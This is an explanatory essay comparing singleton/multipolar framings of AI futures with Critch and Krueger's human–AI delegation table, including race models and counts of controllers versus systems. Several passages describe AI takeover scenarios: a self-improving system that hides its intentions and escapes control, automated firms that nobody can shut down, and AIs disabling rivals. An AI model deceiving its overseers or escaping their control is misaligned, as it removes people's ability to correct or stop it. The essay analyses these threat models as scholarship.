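# Singleton and multipolar AI scenarios: the number of AI systems and the number of people who control them

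## What do "singleton", "multipolar" and the two-by-two of 2020 mean?

Writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort possible futures by how many powers end up in charge. A *singleton* has one power at the top, while a *multipolar* world has several, none of which dominates the rest. A newer scheme, a two-by-two table from 2020, instead sorts situations by the number of human parties and the number of AI systems working for them.

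"Singleton" could naturally refer to a single AI system or to a single controller. In one imaginary case, a hundred states jointly run one AI system, and each has a say in what it does. In another, one person runs a hundred thousand AI systems that obey only that person. Someone who counts systems will call the shared system the singleton, while someone who counts controllers will choose the person.

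### One power at the top, or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He was writing up informal remarks from 2002, and a philosophy journal printed the note in 2006.

Bostrom lists two powers that such an agency would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A country with the world's largest army would not qualify if its rivals could ruin it in a war, because it would lack the first power.

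Because the definition requires a single agency only "at the highest level", many independent agents can pursue their own ends below that level, as they would in a democratic world republic, one of Bostrom's examples. The definition also depends on who is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it. The universe could hold many singletons at once, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.

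Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not mention AI. His examples include a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, and a human dictatorship over the whole world. He groups such different arrangements together because they could all solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, the standard example, every side might be better off if all of them stopped, but no side dares to stop alone. A singleton could make them stop. However, Bostrom allows for good, bad and neutral singletons.

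"Multipolar" is the opposite of "singleton". In the same note, Bostrom writes of a "multipolar world where opposing agencies have significant powers", and contrasts the singleton with a world that has many independent agencies at the top. International relations scholars call a world with one dominant state unipolar and a world with several great powers multipolar.

Writers on AI have adopted these words but haven't agreed on what counts as a pole. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft philosophy paper, calls the outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. *Paths to singleton* contrasts one superintelligent agent that controls everything with multiple agents that each control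 some resources. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) still contrasts a singleton with a fairly stable balance among AIs that compete and cooperate. The classification of a world can depend on the definition. A world of rival governments without advanced AI is multipolar in Bostrom's sense, but it contains no superintelligences, which are what *The Polarity Problem* counts.

### Delegation and the people involved in it

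The 2020 scheme starts at a much smaller scale. It comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, in which Critch and Krueger (2020) surveyed technical research that might help keep AI from causing human extinction. They describe the relationship between people and AI systems as *delegation*, in which humans who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They let only humans delegate in this scheme so that their arguments would not depend on whether an AI system has a point of view of its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include AI systems that delegate to other AI systems or to people, as when a ride-hailing company's software assigns trips to drivers.

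Delegation depends on three human abilities, which Critch and Krueger explain with a chief executive, Alice, who hands work to an employee, Bob. Comprehension is Alice's ability to understand what Bob can do and how he works. Instruction is her ability to get her wishes across to him. Control is her ability to step in when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by cutting off his computer access or firing him. As another example of control, Critch said in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* that if his email account started sending people spam, he would shut it down and reach them some other way. Pulling the plug on a computer could also be called an instruction, but a special one, because it overrides anything typed at the keyboard.

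Critch and Krueger use *stakeholder* for the human side of a delegation. A single stakeholder can be one person, or an institution united enough that an AI system could treat it as one person. A small firm with an agreed plan would probably qualify, but a parliament in a constitutional crisis would not. Critch and Krueger leave open exactly when an institution qualifies, and it is similarly difficult to say what makes one AI system rather than two.

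"Stakeholder" covers two roles that the same people need not hold. A *principal* is a person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts. A *controller* is a person or institution able to instruct, correct or stop the system. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The patients are principals, since the hospital runs the system for their benefit. They can't reprogram it or switch it off, but the hospital's managers can. A system could also have principals and no controller, if it went on serving people who had lost the means to stop it.

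An AI system is *aligned* when it acts according to the values of those it is meant to serve. These could be one human, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a description of a system as aligned is incomplete unless it specifies with whom. Alignment is also different from control. Critch pointed out to the Future of Life Institute that a powerful system might look after people without letting them control it. Conversely, a badly behaved system with a working off switch is controllable but not aligned.

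Critch and Krueger built their report around delegation rather than alignment because alignment gets harder to define as the number of systems or stakeholders grows. Its meaning is fairly clear with one system and one stakeholder, but much less clear when several stakeholders want different things. With several systems, it is also ambiguous, because it could mean that each system matches its own stakeholder's values or that the whole collection matches somebody's values. For example, two rival shops could each have a pricing program that does just what its owner wants, and the two programs together could start a price war that ruins both owners.

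Critch and Krueger settle for a minimal standard for humanity as a whole. They call AI *prepotent* if it would change the Earth at least as much as humans have and no group of humans could stop it. They class prepotent AI as misaligned only if humanity could not survive its deployment. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that setting the threshold at extinction carries an implicit value judgement, and that "unsurvivable" would have been a better word than "misaligned".

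### The four cells, and why they exist

The human side and the AI side of a delegation can each have one member or more than one, which gives four combinations. The human number is always given first. As a mnemonic, Critch and Krueger suggest that humans come before AI "in history, and in importance".

| Cell | Who delegates to what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| single/single | One human stakeholder to one AI system | A person lets an email assistant draft replies |
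| single/multi | One human stakeholder to several AI systems | A company runs AI agents in several departments, with another agent to coordinate them |
| multi/single | Several human stakeholders to one AI system | Colleagues share one office assistant system |
| multi/multi | Several human stakeholders to several AI systems | Two self-driving cars, each with its own passenger, meet at a junction |

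The company with its coordinated agents exists today. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites such a product from the software firm ServiceNow under the heading "singular governance", which means that one organisation controls every agent in the system. The shared office assistant comes from Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. The cars come from Critch and Krueger. Each car has to respect the other vehicle and also protect its own passenger well enough that the passenger keeps paying for rides. "Multi" means only "more than one", so a pair of cars and a national fleet belong in the same cell.

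Critch began using these terms in 2018, in a course he taught at Berkeley on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He told the Future of Life Institute that his students were often unclear about which kind of scenario they meant. Critch and Krueger included the table in the 2020 report partly because they thought technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had concentrated on single/single delegation. They found this focus understandable, because one human with one machine is the simplest case to think about, and getting a machine to do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains.

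They worried that the simple case could mislead, because a method that works well for one person and one machine may not work when many such pairs interact. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when stock-trading algorithms belonging to competing firms interacted and caused the US market to plunge. Critch and Russell put the fall at more than a trillion dollars within minutes.

The evidence that researchers had neglected the other cells is limited. Critch and Krueger compare their report with five earlier research agendas, which appeared between 2014 and 2018, and judge that four of them do not directly address AI systems that serve multiple stakeholders. They allow that the fifth, from 2015, may touch on the problem in its section on law and ethics. The agendas were prominent, but five is a small sample. The comparison also covers only one of the two numbers, because it records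 whether each agenda dealt with several stakeholders but not whether it dealt with several AI systems. Critch and Russell addressed the second number more plainly three years later, when they wrote that most papers on society-wide risks had focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system.

The complaint was about safety research in particular. Computer scientists had long studied groups of machines that work towards a shared goal, and the 2020 report draws on a 2002 mathematical framework for that problem. Safety researchers have since studied groups of AI systems more, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is entirely about them.

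Critch and Krueger still wanted people to work on the simplest case, single/single, with one human and one AI system. Of their twenty-nine proposed research directions, twelve are under single/single, eight under single/multi, five under multi/single and four under multi/multi. The counts lean toward the simpler cells partly because a direction that would help in several cells is listed under the earliest one. But Critch and Krueger also call aligning one system with one human the first prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society, and they doubt that anything more complicated will go well without it.

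### A world order and a working relationship

"Singleton" and "multipolar" describe a world order, specifically whether anyone has power over everyone else. Each cell of the table describes a relation between some humans and some AI systems, which can be as small as one person with an email assistant. A world has only one order, but it can contain millions of these relations at once, spread over all four cells. Every cell has at least one AI system and at least one human stakeholder, but a singleton need not involve any AI.

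The table covers both cases from the beginning. If the hundred states are separate stakeholders, they and their shared system belong in multi/single, and the person with a hundred thousand systems belongs in single/multi. We can't tell from either description who is supreme. The hundred states might face another hundred states with an AI system of their own, and the person with a hundred thousand systems might rule the planet or only run a business.

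## What does the singleton/multipolar axis actually count?

Critics of the singleton/multipolar axis complain that it conflates the number of AI systems with the number of people or institutions that control them. The complaint is mostly wrong about Bostrom's definition of "singleton" but largely right about how people, including Bostrom, went on to use the term.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's examples don't specify the number of AI systems. His world dictatorship and his democratic world republic could each have millions of AI systems or none. The number of people in charge also varies, from one dictator to billions of voters. It could even be zero if his friendly superintelligent machine, which people couldn't stop against its will, also ignored their instructions.

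He also mentions a "transcending upload", a biological mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. If the upload came to dominate the world, it would be a singleton. It is hard to say whether it would be a human or an AI system, but the definition applies either way because the upload is a single agency.

Two of the examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts the shared values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another spreads across the world. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everybody joins. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate world society towards some goal, that society is a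 singleton. It could have no world government and contain billions of people, each with sole control of a private AI system.

Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic". A superintelligent machine in that role could enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise do so little that its subjects hardly noticed it from day to day. It might also deliberately increase the diversity of the agents below it, if that helped it achieve its goals. Many of those agents could be AI systems.

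The definition counts only top-level powers, not AI systems or the people who control them, so it doesn't conflate those two numbers. A world with one top-level power could have almost any number of AI systems and almost any number of people controlling them.

A stronger objection is that Bostrom defines "agency" so broadly that a world with no central authority can count as one agency because its inhabitants agree. If two rival empires slowly came to share the same values, they would at some point become one top-level power, even if nobody signed a treaty or moved a border. It is hard to say when this would happen because the definition is vague, but that vagueness would be just as much of a problem in a world without computers.

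Bostrom finds it plausible that a singleton could arise when "a single agency" gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules), and then stops everyone else from catching up. That agency could be the state that owns the AI system or the AI system itself. Elsewhere in the note he worries that a state, an elite group or an individual might obtain superintelligence and use it to harm everyone else. In that case people control the superintelligence, whereas the friendly machine is itself the ruler. Both outcomes fit the definition of a singleton, and Bostrom had no reason to dwell on the difference in a short note about world order. But it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether to worry about the AI system or the people who control it.

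### One project, one machine, one winner

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider audience. Bostrom asks whether a single project is likely to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The answer depends largely on the speed of the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days, the leading project will probably finish before the next one has started, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

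Here he counts projects, each made up of a group of people and the machine they are building. As long as the people control the machine, it makes little difference which of them we mean. Once they lose control, the project no longer has one set of plans, and we have to say whether the people or the machine has the advantage.

Bostrom knew this, and in several places he distinguishes the people from the AI system. When he asks whether the holder of a decisive advantage would use it to form a singleton, he gives different answers for human organisations and AI systems. People with that advantage might hesitate because they were unsure of success or already had most of what they wanted. They would also have to worry that a smaller group among them would seize power. The United States did not conquer the world in the few years after 1945 when it was the only nuclear power. An AI system might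 have none of these reasons to hold back. The argument makes sense only if a controller with an AI system is a different sort of power from an AI system acting for itself.

Bostrom's discussion of collaboration also separates the number of AI systems from the number of people who control them. If several countries built superintelligence together, the project could have many governments behind it and only one AI system. Bostrom expects that such collaboration could reduce haste, leave more time for work on safety, make violent conflict less likely, and spread the benefits more widely. He also proposes that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. This principle covers whom the system should serve but not who should be able to switch it off.

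The chapter on multipolar outcomes distinguishes the number of AIs from the number of powers. Much of it is about what happens to wages and living standards once people can copy digital workers cheaply. Some of these workers would be *emulations*, software versions of particular human brains. Bostrom suggests that copies of the same emulation might share goals and trust one another so fully that they behaved as a single agent, with individual copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A thousand such copies would perhaps count as only one power. A multipolar world might later turn into a singleton if such groups grew or if the powers agreed to a treaty.

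In the book's most memorable story, however, a single project builds one AI system that can improve itself. The system becomes superintelligent, hides its intentions while it prepares, and then takes over. The number of AI systems that matter stays at one throughout, while the number of controllers drops from one to zero when the system escapes the project's control. A reader who learns what a singleton is from this story will naturally think it means a single superintelligent machine, although Bostrom's definition doesn't say so.

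### What is a team in the race model?

The bundling is tighter in the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model assumes that this AI will transform the world, so only the first one matters. Every team would like to be careful, but being careful slows it down.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

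A team values a safe AI of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a safe AI built by a rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, each of them sets

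*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The reason for the *n* is fairly intuitive. If a team cuts its safety level a little, its chance of winning rises by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of rivals. But the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, and it pays that price only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The more teams there are, the less each one loses by being careless. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%.

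Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The leader needs to be just fast enough that the second team wouldn't gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. If the gap in capability between them is Δ, the leader can be as safe as *s* = Δ/*e*, again with a maximum of 1. Under the same settings, the average gap is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Both figures are higher than those for ignorant teams. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information could make the race more dangerous.

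Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too. But if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is low, a third team can make it slightly safer. This is because the most capable of three teams is on average more capable than the most capable of two, and it can trade some of that extra capability for safety.

Each "team" in this model represents both a controller and an AI system. It is a controller because it has preferences and decides how careful to be. It also represents one AI system because each team is building exactly one, and the winner's system determines what happens to everybody. The number *n* therefore counts both would-be controllers and would-be AI systems, so changing one number in the model always changes the other.

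The model is limited because it doesn't count AI systems separately from the groups that control them. Suppose two of five teams agree to build a single system and govern it jointly. There would be four AI systems, but five groups of people would still expect a say, and they may still dislike one another. The model has to treat the merged pair either as one team with a single set of preferences or as two teams that are still racing. A company that builds ten AI systems also counts as one team, and the model doesn't describe what those systems might do to each other. Enmity captures some of the disagreement between controllers on different teams, but none of the disagreement within a team.

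Critch and Krueger, who cite the model, suggest that developers feel some pressure to race because it is hard for competing parties to share control of one system. A system that could take in the beliefs and values of several parties might remove some of that pressure. The model can't easily represent this remedy because it would need one number for the parties and another for the systems.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked what happens when rival developers each build their own AI and the first one built determines the outcome. Counting AI systems and controllers together does no harm for that question. But because *n* counts pairs of a controller and its AI, their results don't show that having more AI systems is dangerous if one body directs them all, or that having more controllers is dangerous if they share a system.

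### Many services, and an unknown number of owners

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI is likely to arrive as a large collection of services rather than a single superintelligent machine. Each service would do a certain kind of task, such as translating text, designing a chip or writing software, and such services could even automate AI research. People could then have superhuman help with almost anything without relying on a single system that has goals of its own.

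Drexler argues mainly against the assumption that very capable AI must take the form of a unified agent. His alternative involves many AI services, but his argument does much less to settle how many people would control them. One government could own all the services, or millions of customers could rent them. Drexler does list the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of his scenario, but his case against the unified agent would be about as strong however many owners there were.

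Many AI systems therefore do not by themselves make his picture multipolar. If one company directed all the services and nobody could resist it, the world would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though it contained no superintelligent agent.

### Critch and Krueger did not set out to fix the axis

Critch and Krueger's two-by-two table of 2020 has a separate place for each number that the singleton/multipolar axis is supposed to have merged. Their complaint was that research had stayed too much in the single/single cell. Although the table looks like a correction of the axis, they don't present it as one, and their argument doesn't use the words "singleton" or "unipolar".

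Critch and Krueger do disagree with *Superintelligence*, but not about the number of AI systems or the number of people who control them. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger reply that an AI system could threaten human survival without being superintelligent, just as a virus can destroy a large organism simply by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. They also think Bostrom's arguments depend on AI systems behaving roughly like rational agents, which they would rather not assume.

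Critch and Krueger do use the word "multi-polar" twice, in quotation marks, when they propose research on the relationships that form between AI systems. They worry that AI systems might fight a war that leaves the Earth unfit for humans, or form an unexpected coalition that takes power away from humanity. If the research showed that such relationships were too complicated to make safe, researchers could advise the world to build at most one very powerful AI system, avoiding a "multi-polar" path. If the relationships looked manageable, powerful systems might keep one another in check, and research could make the "multi-polar" path safer.

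The poles here are clearly AI systems. Critch and Krueger also keep the number of people separate in the same passage. Their alternative to many powerful systems is one system that serves all of human civilisation, and they add that the world might have to do without even that one if delegation from many people to a single system also proved too difficult. So they use "multi-polar" for a large number of AI systems and another term for the number of people. The charge that the old axis merged the two numbers came later, from critics who found convenient terms for it in the table.

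### Superpowers, superintelligences and organisations

A year after the table appeared, Critch went back to a single axis. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he reports that futurists call a scenario multipolar if it has "multiple AI-enabled superpowers" and unipolar if it has just one. He crosses this distinction with the speed of the takeoff, and puts all his stories on the multipolar side. The phrase "AI-enabled superpower" links AI to power but doesn't specify who holds that power. Such a superpower could presumably be a country with a great many AI systems, or a company run entirely by software.

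In his main story, competing firms sell software that automates management, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Heavily automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all of their human workers. Goods become very cheap. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the businesses are serving people or only keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, no one can shut the companies down, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much. The companies then use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

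At the start of this story, managers and directors can instruct the software or stop it, but by the end nobody can. The number of controllers has fallen from thousands to zero, and this dooms everyone. Yet there are many powerful companies throughout, so the story is classed as multipolar both before and after this loss of control, which is its most important event.

Critch wanted to draw attention to competitive pressure, which he thinks would lead to much the same outcome whoever took each step. He retells the story twice with the same ending, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and then with banks that automate themselves to keep up. A loose idea of a "superpower" may be good enough for an argument designed to hold regardless of who does what, but it is less suitable for asking how many people could still have intervened.

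*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, is more exact about its unit, the superintelligence. It assumes that if superintelligences come to exist and act on their own to gain and keep power, they will shape the future more or less exclusively, so it leaves humans out of the count from the start.

Their basic model shows how thoroughly the humans have gone. A first AI system tries to disable its potential rivals as soon as it can, and a second tries to get its defences ready in time. The outcome depends on how long the attack takes to prepare (AT), how long the defence takes (DT), and how far the second system lags behind the first (LT). The first system ends up alone if

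AT < LT + DT.

In one of their examples, the average lag is 15, the average attack time is 30 and the average defence time is 3, in any unit of time. The lag and defence time add up to 18 on average, well below the average attack time, so the second system nearly always survives and the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3%. If the lag averages 60 and the attack time 6, with the same defence time, a unipolar outcome is almost certain.

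None of the quantities in the inequality refers to an owner, so the condition is the same whether the two systems come from rival governments or from the same company. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people might refuse to build power-seeking systems or find ways to detect and disable dangerous ones, but they leave both possibilities out of the model. I don't think they conflate the number of systems with the number of people who control them, since they say which one they are counting and use it consistently. They tentatively prefer multipolar outcomes, and the danger is that readers will apply that preference to the debate about how many companies or governments should have advanced AI, which the model doesn't address.

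The axis can instead count organisations, distinguishing worlds where one organisation privately controls the AI systems that transform the world from worlds where many do. But this count leaves out which governments the organisations are under. They might all belong to one political bloc, such as the United States and its allies, or be spread across the United States, China, Russia and India. A dozen companies under one government that can give them orders differ greatly from a dozen companies under governments that threaten each other with war.

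Counting organisations also leaves out divisions among the AI systems. Humans might form a single faction while their AI systems split into several camps. Or humans might be divided while AI systems in different countries cooperate better than their owners do. Neither "unipolar" nor "multipolar" alone can describe either case. The answer may also change over time, since a world with many competitors can become a world with one. Anyone who uses the axis to make a prediction therefore has to specify what they are counting and over what period.

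### How far the charge holds

The charge of conflation doesn't hold against Bostrom's definition, which allows any number of AI systems and any number of people in charge, as his own examples show. Critics can say at most that readers can't learn from the word "singleton" how many there are of either.

The charge is much stronger against the way writers have used the axis, but it covers several different faults. The race model merges the two counts by using one symbol for both. The takeover story in *Superintelligence* merges them less explicitly, by giving its single project a single machine. Drexler, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, concentrate on AI systems and leave the number of controllers open or outside the model, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes the result for a claim about controllers. Critch's superpowers raise a different problem, because it is hard to say what the unit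 is.

The worst confusion may come from reading these works together. Each can be clear on its own, but across them "multipolar" describes rival states, competing companies and independent machines, and a reader may assume that evidence about one of these applies to the others.

| Work | Year | What it counts | Does it keep AI count and controller count apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *What is a Singleton?* | 2005 | Decision-making agencies at the highest level | It uses neither count, so it doesn't merge them |
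| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Mostly projects, and later the powers that emerge from them | Yes when it discusses collaboration; no in its main takeover story |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | 2016 | Teams | No; each team is one controller with one AI system |
| Drexler | 2019 | AI services | It multiplies the services and leaves the number of controllers open |
| Critch and Krueger | 2020 | Powerful AI systems, where they write "multi-polar" | Yes; the human number has its own place in the table |
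| Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* | 2021 | "AI-enabled superpowers" | No; a superpower may be people, machines or both |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | 2023 | Superintelligences | It counts only AI systems and sets human control aside |

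## How do the counts come apart, and what counts as one?

The number of controllers, the number of AI systems and the number of top-level powers can each change while the other two stay the same. A few hypothetical scenarios are enough to show this. Deciding what counts as one controller, system or power is harder, because institutions can split and AI systems can be copied.

### Seven worlds, counted three ways

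Three of the worlds below contain escaped AI systems, and in those worlds no human institution is strong enough to resist them. If an AI system had only escaped its owners and was running undetected on somebody's server, it would have no controller, but the world's governments would still be the top-level powers.

| World | Controller count | AI count | Top-level powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world assembly runs the only advanced AI system | 1, if the assembly acts as one body | 1 | 1 |
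| One person rules the world with a million AI systems | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Two rival states divide the world and have one AI system each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One AI system escapes and takes over | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A thousand copies escape, take over and share a goal | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A thousand AI systems escape, take over and have rival goals | 0 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| A thousand firms each run a copy of one vendor's model | 1,001 (the firms and the vendor) | 1,000 | As many as there are independent states |

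Four of these worlds are singletons: those controlled by the assembly, the ruler, the lone escaped AI and the copies with a shared goal. The copies qualify because shared values can make them a single agency in Bostrom's broad sense.

When a thousand firms each run a copy of one vendor's model, it is hard to say how many parties control the systems. Each firm can tell its own copy what to do and switch it off. The vendor can usually retrain the model or withdraw it from everybody at once, which no customer can do.

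We can't work out the number of top-level powers from the number of AI systems and the number of controllers. The world of escaped copies and the world of escaped rivals both have a thousand AI systems and no controllers, but the copies form a single top-level power, while the rivals may form a thousand.

Even when humans control the AI systems, the numbers of controllers and systems don't determine the number of top-level powers. The two rival states have two controllers, two AI systems and two top-level powers. If two ministries of a world government each controlled one AI system, there would still be two controllers and two systems, but only one top-level power. If a third state had nuclear weapons but no AI, it could hold off the two rivals and raise the number of top-level powers to three without adding a controller or an AI system.

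The two counts don't show who can overrule whom. A cabinet can overrule the ministries, but nobody can overrule the rival states. Similarly, you could count the landlords and buildings in a city without learning how many governments it was under.

A single cell of the two-by-two can therefore include both singleton and multipolar scenarios, so the two-by-two is not a finer version of the singleton/multipolar axis. Single/multi includes the ruler with a million AI systems, who is a singleton, and also a small business with ten, which could exist in a singleton or a multipolar world. Multi/multi includes both the rival states and the ministries.

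### The missing zero

Three of the seven worlds have no controllers, so they don't fit in any cell of the two-by-two. Every cell requires at least one human stakeholder, because only humans delegate in Critch and Krueger's scheme.

Critch and Krueger treat loss of control as something that can go wrong in any of the four cells, not as a fifth cell, even though their report is about AI that humanity might be unable to stop. One person can lose control of one system, and a group of governments can lose control of many. They also point out that the internet already has no owner and would be hard to shut down by legitimate means.

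People could lose control of an AI system in stages. Critch and Krueger allow that people might still be able to channel or direct the effects of a prepotent system even if nobody could stop it. Someone who could steer the system but not stop it would still count as a controller, though a weak one, so the controller count would reach zero only when nobody could stop or steer it.

Zero does appear in a survey that Critch published in November 2020, five months after the report. He rated ten areas of AI research by how much they might help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and labelled each with the simplest arrangement of humans and AI systems to which it applies.

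The label "Zero/Single" went to out-of-distribution robustness, which is about keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those in training, and to agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they make decisions. "Zero/Multi" went to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error while they interact.

These labels describe research problems, not AI takeover. A researcher can study whether a vision system still works in fog without specifying whom it serves, so the simplest version of that problem includes no people. Critch labelled preference learning "Single/Single" because a system can learn preferences only if somebody has them.

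Critch considered the zero-human areas among the less helpful ones. On a scale he called entirely subjective, he gave them one, three and two points out of ten, while the three areas that involve several people got six, seven and eight. He worried that multi-agent reinforcement learning could make fleets of machines better at cooperating without humans, who might gradually lose influence. But this worry was about the consequences of the research and did not affect the zero-human label.

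We could add Critch's zero to the controller count, which would give the table two more cells. The lone escaped AI would belong in zero/single. But zero/multi would include both the copies with a shared goal, which are at peace, and the AI systems with rival goals, which may be at war.

### A thousand copies of one model

Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate if they pass a test called *operational separation*. Each system must run on its own physically or virtually separate unit of computing. Bandwidth, the amount of information that flows per second, must be relatively high among the sensors, processors and actuators inside a unit and relatively low between units.

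Suppose a thousand copies of a language model are each helping a different customer. A great deal of numerical data moves within each copy for every word it writes, but the copies exchange at most a few written messages with each other. The test therefore counts a thousand AI systems, and it would do so even if they all worked for one company on one project.

The word "virtually" matters because AI systems don't have fixed bodies. Two copies can share a computer, and one conversation can move between data centres. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises this as a problem for counting AI individuals. If we assign one individual to each piece of hardware, it is unclear how to count hardware that runs several models. One alternative is to add up all the computation, which avoids questions of identity but doesn't give a number of systems.

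The test is also vague, because it sets no threshold for "relatively high" or "relatively low". A data centre might look like one unit to outsiders and thousands to its engineers. Critch and Krueger's general definition of an "AI system" covers any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, so a whole fleet could be one system under the definition and many under the test. They accept that both views can be useful, but they advise against treating a fleet as a single agent, because engineers would then overlook the problems of how much freedom to give each unit and how to divide responsibilities among them.

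The number of AI systems can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will train models to start and coordinate as many instances as a task needs, so one system could become a hundred and return to one within hours. The counting rule in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theory of how populations of cooperating AI systems grow, would keep the number steadier. It treats an AI system and the subagents it directs as one unit when they act as one system, and it counts copying a model as adding to the population only if this results in another active system that can help to add more.

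One reason to count the thousand copies as one system is that they have the same *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that largely determine its behaviour. As a result, they tend to make the same mistakes.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strong this tendency was in a simulated betting market. Ten agents, all running the same small language model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.70, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. If *N* agents have an error correlation of *ρ*, their forecasts are worth about as much as those of

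*E* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. For ten agents and a correlation of 0.70, *E* is about 1.4. When *N* gets very large, *E* approaches 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4, so a thousand copies would add almost nothing to what ten could provide. Begin and colleagues tested groups of up to forty agents. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, and one agent working alone got 70%.

This workshop paper used fairly small models and questions with two possible answers. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors look more alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. The agents in the betting market tended to fail together on hard questions and succeed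 together on easy ones. A class of unrelated students would do that to some extent too, even though each student is a separate person. The figure of 1.4 is a rough estimate of how much independent information the group provides, and doesn't measure the number of AI systems.

Copies with the same weights can also behave quite differently. When Begin and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. When they told some agents to bet against the truth, those agents' errors correlated negatively with the honest agents' errors, so a short instruction was enough to turn copies into opponents. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports experiments on groups of seventeen agents. GPT agents synchronized when they received a numerical summary of what the group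 was doing. Claude agents synchronized when they received a histogram and the agents' influence on one another was at the stronger setting.

Agents can also form a collective with very little contact. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of short-lived agents that used a public wiki without being asked to cooperate, and found that copying whatever was on the page could explain most of the group's patterns.

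Another option is to count vendors. Different companies' models are more varied than copies of one model, but perhaps not by much. Begin and colleagues found an error correlation of about 0.40 between models from four families, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more alike among models from the same company, and also among larger models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of providers may overstate a group's diversity.

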